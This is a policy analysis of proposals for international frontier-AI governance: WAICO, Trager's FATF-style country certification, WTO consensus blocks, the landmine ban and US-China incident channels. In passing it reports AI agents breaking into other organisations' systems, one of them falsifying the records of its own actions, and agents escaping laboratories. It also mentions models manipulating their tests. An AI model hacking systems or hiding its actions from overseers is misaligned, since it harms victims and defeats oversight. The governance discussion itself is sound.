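The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In an article-by-article review, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI together and promote safe and trustworthy systems, and the others concern access, development and cooperation. Its functions have a similar emphasis: matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it,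 building skills, coordinating strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source work. None of the functions he lists is to test frontier models, collect incident reports or inspect data centres.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might later adopt legally binding principles. That would require a broad reading of its functions, such as aligning standards and building consensus. In November the Chinese spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

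WAICO has a secretariat and a decision-making Council. Two thirds of the members must attend for a vote to be valid. The Council must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so on paper China has no veto. With all 38 signatories as members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could carry a decision. With the original 29, the numbers would be 20 and 14. (Magliveras gives 13 votes, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3.) Abstentions normally don't count as votes, so they could lower the number of votes needed further.

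The treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it later that month, according to the broadcaster Vesti. One more country would be enough. China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives the ratifications, according to Klerk.ru.

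Such a low threshold lets an organisation start quickly but gives the first few members a great deal of influence. If WAICO began with three members, two could hold a valid meeting and, if they agreed, take a decision. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. The early members could write the rules of procedure, set everyone's contributions and decide on applications before most of the signatories had a vote.

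The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute* allowed signatories that had not yet ratified it to vote at the first session of the assembly and win seats on the council, but they lost these rights afterwards. A safety coalition could copy this clause so that countries with slow parliaments can help write the first rules but still have a reason to ratify.

WAICO's funding rules are less suitable for a safety body. Members pay under a class system borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept gifts from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. A developer could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates standards for its products. A body that judged models or certified governments would need to refuse such gifts, or at least keep them away from the staff who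 make those judgements.

Outside experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 calls it part of a Chinese strategy to build parallel institutions and make state control of technology look normal. He argues that it can succeed without replacing existing forums, because its members can carry Chinese ideas into them. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a framework for training and technology projects that China already runs with individual countries. She adds that WAICO could improve safety if it led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. Her description better fits the functions listed in the treaty, though Caster is concerned about what such projects could lead to over many years.

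### Trager's plan to certify countries

Trager published his proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He wants a new standard-setting body that would treat AI roughly as the FATF treats money laundering, and thinks governments could build it within months. It would judge countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. Trager describes the following steps:

1. Governments found the body through a summit or ministerial declaration.
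2. Its members adopt safety standards. These could forbid the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of developers. AI could develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision, and people would have to be able to stop the process.
3. Each member writes the standards into its own law.
4. The body certifies the countries that meet the standards and publicly identifies those that do not.
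5. Members trade in AI technology only with compliant countries. They can refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and withhold chips, cloud computing and advanced models from those countries.

Some members would have a lot to withhold. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany supplies optical equipment for those machines, and South Korea makes memory. Trager expects the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, but he would start without them if necessary.

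Much of the plan comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which Trager and many colleagues proposed a milder alternative to inspections. Their International AI Organization would have certified "jurisdictions", meaning countries or territories with their own laws. Members could ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and control exports of specialised hardware to them. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so each new member would make staying outside more expensive. The new essay relies more on the FATF as a model.

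Trager points out that inspectors don't have to visit California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, because US laws and executive orders are public. But a reviewer also has to find out whether companies obey them. The FATF judged countries mainly by their laws for more than 20 years before it began to grade results systematically, and an AI body would have to start sooner.

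Trager writes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. So a developer could comply with a reporting law in good faith and still miss an incident. This makes another of his ideas, collecting data from the companies that supply computing power, more valuable than reading laws, because a cloud provider might notice unusual activity that is missing from a developer's own records. Collecting this data works less well when the provider and the developer belong to the same company, as at Google.

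The FATF's penalties work because banks fear losing access to the dollar. American regulators can fine a foreign bank billions of dollars, so banks often leave a blacklisted country rather than run extra checks on each customer. The United States therefore helps write the list and also enforces it. In AI, the country with the most power to enforce the standards would also be home to most of the companies that had to meet them.

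To persuade the United States and China to join, Trager would give both permanent seats in the core group, which would decide by consensus, but he would not exempt them from the rules. Unless certification had a separate voting rule, either government could block a finding against itself. The OECD's bribery group prevents this with consensus minus one, which denies the country under review a veto, but a great power might refuse to join on those terms. The plan would therefore be most reliable for middle-sized countries that want chips and cloud services, and least reliable for the two countries where an accident is most likely.

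A declaration also cannot change trade law. WTO members have promised not to discriminate between one another's products, and a ban on AI services from uncertified countries might break that promise. Governments would probably have to defend the ban under the WTO's national security exception, separately in each dispute.

Trager's estimate of a few months is plausible for founding the body and writing its first standards, since the FATF needed about nine months. Penalties took the FATF longer, and it published its first list 11 years after its founding. An AI body could move faster because it has a model to copy, but its reviewers would still need national laws to review. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a law for the United States that would require outside testing of every model above a certain amount of computing power and create a legal right to block releases. If Congress passed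 such a law, the American part of the first review would be fairly simple.

### Duplicated work and forum shopping

Many researchers doubt that AI needs another institution. Huw Roberts and three colleagues argued in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that rivalry between states and the problems of existing institutions make a powerful new central body unlikely. They would rather strengthen and better coordinate the institutions that already deal with AI. A new body hires from the same small pool of experts as existing ones, asks companies similar questions and may reach different conclusions.

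A new body's extra meetings are hardest on small governments. Kenya belongs to the International Network, signed the agreement on WAICO and supported the September Call. If the Call led to another organisation, the same few officials in Nairobi would have to follow its work too, or leave it to countries with bigger ministries.

Overlap also encourages forum shopping, in which a government goes to whichever institution is most likely to give it what it wants. Suppose Trager's body and WAICO both certified countries as safe places to develop AI. A government that failed the stricter review could apply for the easier certificate and tell its trading partners that it met an international standard. The stricter body would then have to choose between losing members and relaxing its rules.

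Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed these problems in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a single organisation has more political weight and spares governments the expense of attending many. But it can be slow to set up and change, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. They thought forum shopping could help or harm, depending on how governments designed the institutions. They warned above all that a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones, because everyone would be stuck with it.

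It may no longer be possible to keep AI governance in a single institution. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. Since then governments have added the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO. Deciding against a new body will not prevent forum shopping, because there are already many forums to choose from. The coalition may also give up a chance to push an older institution to improve, if IRENA did have that effect on the IEA.

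This reply is convincing for research and training, where two institutions can do similar work without much harm, but it is weaker for incident reports. Trager notes that the agents of Tencent, a Chinese developer, have hacked other systems too. If Tencent's incidents went to one registry and OpenAI's to another, the staff at both might miss that the two escapes had used the same weakness. Before opening a second registry, its founders should therefore agree with the operators of the first on a common format and a way to exchange urgent warnings.

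Founding states can also give the body a fixed term. Ministers renewed the FATF's mandate for fixed periods until 2019, so its supporters had to justify keeping it every few years. A similar clause would let an AI coalition close its body, or merge it into a better one, without first winning a vote to abolish it.

The FATF offers a model for certificates in which many organisations apply one set of rules. Nine regional bodies, each with its own members and meetings, review countries against the FATF's standards, which about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply. A coalition could leave regional reviews to the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations on the same terms. WAICO could also conduct them, though neither Beijing nor the coalition seems at all likely to suggest it.

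## When other members can block: staying or leaving

Under a consensus rule, a coalition needs the consent of governments that will never take part in its work. They don't have to support the project, but any of them can block it by objecting. Suppose each member of an organisation had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, whatever the others did. The proposal would pass 68 per cent of the time in the OECD, which has 38 members (0.99^38), and 19 per cent of the time in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166. Real governments watch each other, and a reluctant one often keeps quiet and lets another take the blame for blocking, but a proposal that hardly anyone opposes can still easily fail.

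Members have blocked two plurilateral agreements from joining the WTO's rulebook, one on investment and one on electronic commerce. Such agreements can be added "exclusively by consensus", a rule quoted in The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). Even countries that would have no duties under an agreement can therefore keep it out.

### Investment: 131 members in favour, one against

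The agreement on investment facilitation would have governments publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify the paperwork. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (Sauvant and Aggarwal, 2026) describes it as modest by design, since it gives foreign companies no new market access and no new way to take governments to arbitration. By March 2026, 131 WTO members supported it, 94 of them developing countries.

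India kept the agreement off the agenda of a ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. Over the next two years, members discussed it eleven times in the General Council, which takes decisions between conferences (Comont, *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision*, 2026). India, Türkiye and South Africa kept objecting. South Africa stopped objecting in December 2025, and Türkiye had stopped by the next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, where India alone blocked the agreement. The other 34 members that had not joined did not object.

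India says it supports the agreement's aims but that a trade organisation is the wrong place for them, as Nandi reported in *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum*. A Delhi think tank quoted in the same article describes a broader worry that deals among some members could push aside subjects such as farm subsidies and leave the WTO to the big economies. India buys grain from its farmers at guaranteed prices and wants the WTO to accept this scheme permanently. As long as every new agreement needs India's consent, India can offer that consent in return, and no change to the investment text could have met the worry that its own subjects would be pushed aside.

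An AI coalition could have the same trouble at the OECD. A government might hold up an incident registry it has no problem with in order to win a concession on something else, such as the taxation of technology companies. If its objections barely mention the registry, redrafting the registry's rules won't help. The coalition would do better to find out what the government wants and who could grant it.

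In September 2026 India circulated principles for accepting plurilateral agreements after all. Under these principles, the agreements should, for example, leave the rights of non-participants untouched and not use up money that the WTO needs to help poorer members. Experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to look more conciliatory, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). Members still have to turn the principles into safeguards, possibly as part of a much larger WTO reform, and the investment agreement remains outside the WTO rulebook.

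### E-commerce: going ahead with the host's help but not its consent

Supporters of the e-commerce agreement finished the text in 2024 and first asked to add it to the WTO rulebook in February 2025, but India and others blocked it twice. So 66 members announced on 28 March 2026 that they would bring it into force among themselves while still seeking to add it to the rulebook. They account for about 70 per cent of world trade and include China, the EU, Britain and Japan, but not the United States. The agreement makes electronic signatures and invoices legally valid, requires participants to have laws protecting online consumers, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between them, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

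The E-Commerce Agreement takes effect once 45 members have ratified it. The group, which has since grown to 67, hopes to reach that number by mid-2027. Its Singaporean coordinator calls the target "ambitious but feasible" in eTrade for all's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Governments are still completing their domestic procedures. Switzerland, for example, is consulting the public until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler notes in *WTO* (2026).

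The group moved its agreement outside the WTO's rules but still relies on WTO staff. It asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary and receive the ratifications, and it uses some of the secretariat's time. In July the United States and Brazil, which normally accept plurilateral work, joined India and Pakistan in questioning the arrangement, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) on Trade β Blog. Pakistan objected only to the use of WTO staff without the members' permission, not to the agreement's substance. The dispute continued in October, when the United States said the director-general had no authority to act as depositary and the EU said she did.

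Jane Kelsey, a trade law scholar in New Zealand, fears that members will stop seeking consensus if they can get the WTO's services without it, and that the most powerful members would gain most. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports her argument and the secretariat's reply that no WTO rule forbids the director-general from serving as depositary for other agreements. Kelsey's concern about the precedent is reasonable, but countries outside the agreement take on no new duties, and the burden on them is small so far. According to the Third World Network, a group critical of the agreement, the director-general has described the staff resources involved as limited and said that the participants would have to work out how to manage any additional support.

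An AI coalition could copy this arrangement for a treaty that mostly requires countries to change their own laws, because a depositary's job is largely clerical. The arrangement would suit an incident registry much less, because a registry needs daily support from its host, and a host whose members had refused consent could hardly provide that for long.

Going ahead without the blocking member may also put pressure on it. Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* quotes a senior European diplomat who called the e-commerce deal a message to India and others that "we will proceed anyway". India published its principles less than six months later. But The Indian Express links the change to a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies and to India's talks with China, so the e-commerce deal was at most one of several reasons.

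The United States has used the same tactic. At Yaoundé, Brazil and Türkiye blocked the extension of a 28-year-old WTO-wide ban on e-commerce duties. Within days, 23 countries, including the United States, promised not to charge each other these duties, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026).

### The agreement that needed nobody's consent

In December 1996, 29 governments agreed at a WTO conference in Singapore to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar goods. They did not need the other members' consent, because each WTO member keeps its own list of maximum tariffs and is free to lower them. The participants changed their own lists in the same way at the same time.

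The 29 original participants in the Information Technology Agreement had to give the lower tariffs to every WTO member, including those that cut nothing in return. To limit this free-riding, the agreement was to take effect only if countries with about 90 per cent of world trade in these products had joined by April 1997. The original 29 had about 83 per cent, but enough others joined in time, and the first cuts followed in July. More than 80 WTO members now take part.

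Governments could do something similar on AI. Each would pass the same law on reporting incidents, and the laws would take effect together once enough countries had passed them. No host would have to consent, because every parliament would be using powers it already has.

A 90 per cent threshold would not work for AI, though. If the coalition measured its coverage by its share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, it could reach at most 85 per cent without China and 25 per cent without the United States. The clause would remove small countries' veto but give China and the United States one each. A coalition that expects to start without them should count countries instead, as the e-commerce group did when it chose a threshold of 45.

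### Leaving: the ban on landmines

The best-known case of states leaving a blocked forum began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In May 1996 its members, negotiating by consensus, agreed to restrict antipersonnel mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated.

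The negotiating states finished the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for the mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

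Since then, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all known minefields from their territory, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). None of this required Russia or the United States to take part, since a country that clears a field can farm it again whatever they do.

The treaty has had a weaker effect on the 35 states outside it, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch now counts 15 outside the treaty that make them or have not ruled it out, and legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The treaty did not cause all of this decline, since the United States had already banned its own exports in 1992. The restraint has also not held in wartime. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the United States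 supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

Russia's war has also led five states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, the first withdrawals in its history. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and Finland and Poland followed that summer. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland in February. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

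Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while the war lasts. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful because the treaty does not allow a country to suspend its duties, and a country that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until the war ends.

The five countries that left the mine ban treaty all border Russia or its ally Belarus. A ban without Russia is still worthwhile for most of the 162 remaining members, but it stopped being worthwhile for Finland once its government thought it might need mines against a Russian invasion. Eight months after leaving, Finland helped launch the September Call on frontier AI, so it presumably doesn't object to international rules in general.

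The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was less successful from the start, although 122 governments adopted it at the UN in July 2017, as many as had signed the mine ban. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and none has given up a warhead because of it. The treaty may add to the stigma on nuclear weapons, but its members had almost none of their own to destroy.

### Waiting: autonomous weapons

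Since 2014, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They failed to open treaty negotiations at their 2021 review conference and met for the next conference from 16 to 21 November 2026.

At UN talks on killer robots, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations immediately. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates agreed to two years of work on rules that may or may not be legally binding. The text says "develop" because some delegates objected even to the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at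 UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). That is generous but has some basis. Under the 2021 mandate, experts were to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. Five years later, governments have at least agreed to work on the rules themselves.

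To judge whether such a forum is slow or blocked, it helps to look at what the objectors object to. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that in 2024 Russia would accept the rules of procedure for the convention's annual meeting only if they restricted observers, so the members had to meet informally. A government that fights over agendas and observers is probably trying to prevent a result, whatever is in the text. The number of objectors matters too. In the investment talks it fell from three to one, while on autonomous weapons Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules throughout.

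The surest way to find out whether a forum is still usable is to ask an objector what it would accept, and by when. The United States gave a fairly clear answer in a working paper of 4 November, which argued that governments can adopt non-binding rules faster, update them more easily, and avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify them. So the coalition can use the forum to agree on guidelines but not a treaty. Similarly, the United States might accept a voluntary incident registry at the OECD but veto a compulsory one. Its argument about updating has some force for AI, because test methods go out of date within months. The argument is weaker for incident reports, because developers are most tempted to keep quiet about the worst incidents.

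Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also move to a forum that votes. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly has voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, and more than 120 countries want such a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

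The states that want a treaty have probably stayed in Geneva because a treaty without the main military powers would miss most of the weapons that worry them. Austria, however, has warned that a weak definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The powers that object lose nothing by delay, because they can keep developing the weapons in the meantime.

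### Would leaving work for frontier AI?

These cases suggest that leaving pays when the rule is useful without the blockers. Clearing a minefield passes that test, and so do e-commerce rules among countries that trade heavily with one another. A nuclear ban without nuclear powers mostly fails it. For frontier AI the answer depends on the job, because a few states host nearly all the developers. Suppose a coalition had to leave its host and work without both the United States and China:

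| Job | What the coalition could still do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Review published research | Developers' unpublished evidence |
| Shared evaluation methods | Test models whose weights anyone can download | Assured access to unreleased models |
| Safety standards | Apply them to models sold in its members' markets | Control over training and testing abroad |
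| Incident reporting | Collect reports from victims and from its members' own developers | Incidents that only a foreign developer has noticed |
| Verification | Inspect data centres in its members' territory | About 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers |
| Convening states at a threshold | Coordinate its members' defences | A government that can readily order the developer to stop |
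| Binding limits | Restrain its members' own companies | Nearly all the companies that the limits are for |

Binding limits on dangerous AI experiments look even less promising than the landmine ban did in 1997. Giving up mines at least left a country with fewer of them in its own soil, but forbidding these experiments at home gives it little protection from an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

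The developers could make up for some of this. American companies will sometimes make promises that the US government won't, as they did in the Paris Call. But they can keep those promises only as long as their government allows it, as Britain found when it lost early access to new American models in September.

Among the more ambitious jobs, incident reporting would survive the departure best, provided the coalition collected reports from victims as well as developers. Australia could report, without asking Washington, that an OpenAI agent had got into its health statistics. A registry of such break-ins could warn other members and show which methods the agents had used. It would miss escapes that the developer contained in time, and reports of other escapes would often arrive late.

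A coalition blocked by an American veto at the OECD could therefore open a registry for victims' reports elsewhere, with its own staff, and keep the proposal for developers' reports under discussion at the OECD. The e-commerce group is following both tracks at the WTO. If the United States later agreed to share what its companies report, the coalition could merge the two sets of reports, as long as it had used a common format from the start.

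## Choosing the members and giving others a reason to join

Without the United States and China, a coalition on frontier AI could still warn its members of break-ins, but it would have little influence over the companies that build the models. Its founders must therefore decide how much they would give up to bring either country in. Alternatively, the two countries could address AI safety between themselves, or the founders could invite every state from the start.

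### Which states each job needs

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and AI developers are about as concentrated in the two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent are Chinese. The best-known developers elsewhere, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, are much smaller.

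More countries help make chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. China is trying to build its own supply, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the second-tier H200.

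| Job | Hard to do without | Also valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | No single state | The US and China, whose developers hold much of the evidence |
| Shared evaluation methods | The US, for unreleased models | Britain and Singapore, which have led joint tests |
| Safety standards | The US, home of most frontier developers | The EU, a market few developers can ignore |
| Incident reporting | The US and China, for developers' reports | Any country whose systems an agent attacks |
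| Verification | The US and China, where most of the computing power is | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which could help trace chips |
| Convening states at a threshold | The developer's home state | States with strong cyber defences |
| Binding limits | The US and China | Others with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates |

Taiwan is difficult to include because it does not belong to the UN and Beijing objects to anyone treating it as a state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and a coalition that wanted Taiwanese chip records could likewise admit it without calling it a state.

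Which members the coalition needs also depends on where it sets its limits. Many proposals would regulate any model whose training takes more than a certain number of calculations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. The highest would mainly cover large companies in a few countries, but the lowest would also cover universities and start-ups in dozens of countries, so the coalition would need those countries' governments too.

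### Washington and Beijing by themselves

An agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier AI development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, explains that binding limits need both countries because slowing down makes sense for either only if it is confident that the other is slowing down too. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), doesn't expect the two to trust each other or agree on values. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more and more AI research by itself or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Neither could verify the other's compliance perfectly, but cheating would have to carry enough risk and expense that it was not worthwhile.

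The two governments are still far from anything like this. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), and officials held the first round in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it.

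In November Bessent said the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is not clear whether the alert channel is working yet.

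Even a hotline requires some preparation at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments must first require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes the September agreement may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Some Chinese experts have similarly modest hopes. One, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on evaluation, terminology and incident warnings.

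An arrangement between two governments is also fragile. The United States and China held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The delegations were also badly matched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings.

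A hotline between Washington and Beijing would give other countries no right to the warnings. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian database again, the hotline would not oblige Washington to call either Beijing or Canberra. Brookings lists whether to expand the dialogue to other countries among the questions the two sides still have to settle.

### An American-led group without China

The most detailed plan for an allied coalition is in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, spread the economic benefits of AI, and defend each other against hostile uses of it. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression.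 The plan aims to steadily increase both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside. Amodei would start with democracies but later admit any country prepared to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

He took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian a week later. At a closed lunch on 17 June he told leaders that countries should cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a trade in chips that excluded China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports this as a plan to exclude China from the whole coalition, whereas The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* applies the exclusion to the chip trade. Amodei's essay fits The Next Web's account better, since it doesn't permanently ban any country. In practice the condition on repression would keep China out as long as its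 government relies on mass surveillance. Wagman reports that by September Amodei was also calling for limits on the pace of AI development that would eventually include China.

An American-led group would have a lot to offer, because its members would control most frontier models and nearly all the equipment for making advanced chips. Many of them already share military secrets, so they could probably exchange sensitive incident reports sooner than a group that included China. Anthropic argues that a large democratic lead would also make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. It might, but China could equally respond to a widening gap by taking more risks to catch up.

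OpenAI has been less consistent about who should belong:

- In May 2026 it supported a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).
- In June Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.
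- After the lunch in Évian, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a US-led forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).
- In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported.
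- On 21 September the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026), in which it asked the United States to lead work on technical standards.

The September plan would use existing networks of countries including India, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea. The standards would cover measurement, human oversight of automated research, and incident reports, but would not by themselves require anyone to license or approve a model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Allies could agree on such standards without China, but an organisation that slows frontier development, as OpenAI wanted in June, could hardly work without Chinese participation. OpenAI also promised in September to advocate common ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, so it has not dropped the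 more ambitious goal.

The US seems willing to lead a group on standards and access. Trump and senior officials discussed a US-led effort in Évian, and the G7 Research Group mentions later reports of a "trusted partner" programme that would widen access to American models. Trump is much less interested in common limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying "I'm not looking to open it up" about sharing the American lead with China.

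For allies, the biggest risk is that the group's leader will treat them as outsiders. The June order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models made no exception for Canadians or Japanese. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Andrea Renda, who studies AI policy at a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Before they accept new duties, allies should ask for a clause that protects access for any member that complies. The United States might refuse, but allies would then know that membership does not guarantee them access.

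### Middle powers first

The governments behind the September Call could begin without the United States or China, and neither country would have a veto over their work. They could pool their testers, report attacks to one another and adopt the same rules for models sold in their markets. The United States could still join later.

Such a group has little to withhold from the countries it most wants to influence. It could threaten to hold back ASML's chip-making machines, but they contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in their export. Most members also depend on American cloud services, and many on American military protection. They could use their numbers better in negotiations over access to American models. Britain had to lobby alone in October to restore its institute's early access. Twenty governments asking for the same written terms would be harder to put off, and smaller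 members such as Estonia or Kenya would get terms they could not win alone.

### Every state from the start

Universal membership leaves a reckless developer with no country to move to, and leaves no government excluded and with a reason to found a rival organisation. It also includes future victims, wherever they are. But 193 governments can't keep an unrepaired weakness secret, and those that care least about safety would slow the rest.

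China favours a global role for the UN but has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It offers other countries open-source AI, as Roytburg describes, and negotiates separately with the United States on incidents. China therefore does not need to choose a single membership, and a coalition that offers it a place competes with organisations in which it already has more influence.

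### When joining pays

Governments outside a coalition may benefit from its work anyway. If its tests make a model safer, the model is safer for everyone who uses it. One remedy for such free-riding is a club, a group that reserves some benefits for its members. A government has a material reason to join a club if

cost of complying < loss from exclusion.

Suppose complying would cost a country $200 million a year in inspectors, tests and delayed products, while losing all its foreign chips, cloud services and AI models would cost $1 billion. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of those supplies, the country should join once members provide more than 20 per cent of them.

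| Situation | Expected yearly loss from exclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Members provide 10 per cent of supplies | $100 million | Stay out |
| Members provide 75 per cent | $750 million | Join |
| Members provide 75 per cent, but there is only a one-in-four chance that they enforce the exclusion | About $188 million | Stay out |
| Members provide 75 per cent, but outsiders can replace four fifths of what is lost | $150 million | Stay out |

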